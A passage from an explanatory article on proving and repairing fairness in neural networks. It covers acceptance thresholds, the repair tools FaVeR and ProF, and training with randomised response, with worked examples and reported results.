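### Accepting a network

Xie and colleagues suggest that a user could accept a network whose fairness score reaches a threshold such as 95%. DeepGemini's score is a lower bound, so if the tool ran out of time, a network that scored below the threshold may still be fair enough. For a German credit network that just reaches 95%, the remaining 5% covers almost 22 trillion possible applicants, and the score does not show whether real applicants are among them.

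A fairness threshold needs an accuracy threshold alongside it, because a network that gives everyone the same decision scores 100% for fairness. The accuracy threshold must be well above what a constant answer would achieve, because Zhang and Sun's untrained network for the Adult data, which Fairify proved fair, already had an accuracy of 75.4%, compared with about 83.2% after training.

### Repairing a network

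If a network fails, its developers can try to repair it, but this repair removes only the direct influence of the protected attribute. The network that favours the northern district would need no repair for race, because its score is already 100%.

Fayyazi and colleagues presented the repair tool FaVeR at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025. Its verifier combines a SAT solver, which proposes combinations of active and inactive neurons, with a convex solver, which checks whether any inputs produce them. When it finds a discriminatory pair, FaVeR compares each neuron's value for the two people in the pair and selects the neurons with the largest differences. It changes their weights, starting from the last layer, and reverses any change that lowers accuracy too much. Then it runs the verifier again.

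In the hiring network, the value of neuron h1 differs by 0.5 between the woman and the man with score 1 and three years of experience, and the value of h2 differs by 0.7. FaVeR's cut-off is halfway between the smallest and largest differences, so of these two neurons it would select h2. Its rule subtracts a small fraction of each weight's absolute value from that weight. With a fraction of 10%, the weights for score, experience and gender change from −0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 to −0.22, 0.36 and 0.63, which weakens the effect of gender. But if the gender weight were −0.7, the rule would change it to −0.77 and strengthen the effect. The proof that small updates always reduce unfairness assumes that this does not happen.

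The proof also doesn't guarantee that FaVeR will make a network completely fair, but the final run of the verifier can confirm that it has. Fayyazi and colleagues tested 26 networks and found 23 of them unfair. After repair, the verifier found no discriminatory pair in any of them. No network lost more than 2.29 percentage points of accuracy, and every repair took less than two and a half minutes.

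Some of the repaired networks may have become fair by giving everyone the same decision. That is the simplest explanation for why all five German credit networks ended with an accuracy of exactly 69.33%, which REGLO, an earlier repair method, also reached on this data. On the Adult data, FaVeR's average accuracy was 80.09%, compared with 62.97% for REGLO.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the software engineering conference ASE in November 2025, describes a method called ProF. ProF starts from 100 people in the training data instead of discriminatory pairs. For each person, it bounds the values in the last hidden layer over all similar people. It first adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent to narrow these bounds, while trying to preserve accuracy. It then looks for the smallest change to the final layer that guarantees everyone in each set of similar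 people the same decision.

The guarantee covers only these 100 people and those similar to them. Elsewhere the evidence comes from measurements, averaged over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute:

| | Before repair | After ProF | After the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair share of the 100 people | 9.22% | 0% | 2.78% |
| Unfair share of the dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% | 3.02% |
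| Unfair share of random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | 1.31% |

ProF took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. Its reductions outside the 100 people are large but not certified, whereas FaVeR's final check covers the whole input space.

### Training with a fairness certificate

Zhang and Sun start with a provably fair network and try to keep it fair during training, so that it needs no repair. They randomly change the protected attribute using randomised response, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. Each time the training uses a person's record, it keeps the true protected value with probability e^γ/(e^γ + k − 1), where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If gender has two possible values and γ = 0, each is equally likely to be used. The method chooses γ so that the expected updates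 do not favour any group. It does not change correlated attributes, so the network can still learn from them.

The tests covered nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. With the method, changing the protected attribute never changed the decision for anyone in the test data. With ordinary training, changing gender changed the decision for 74% of the law students. Average accuracy fell only from 80.84% to 80.17%, although on COMPAS it fell from 72.53% to 67.75%. Training on the Adult data took about 2% longer than usual.

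Zhang and Sun call the trained networks certified and consider a final verification unnecessary, but they ran the verifier only on the untrained networks. Their proof covers only the expected effect of an update, so the 100% they report for the trained networks is a share of the people in the test data, not a certified share of the input space.
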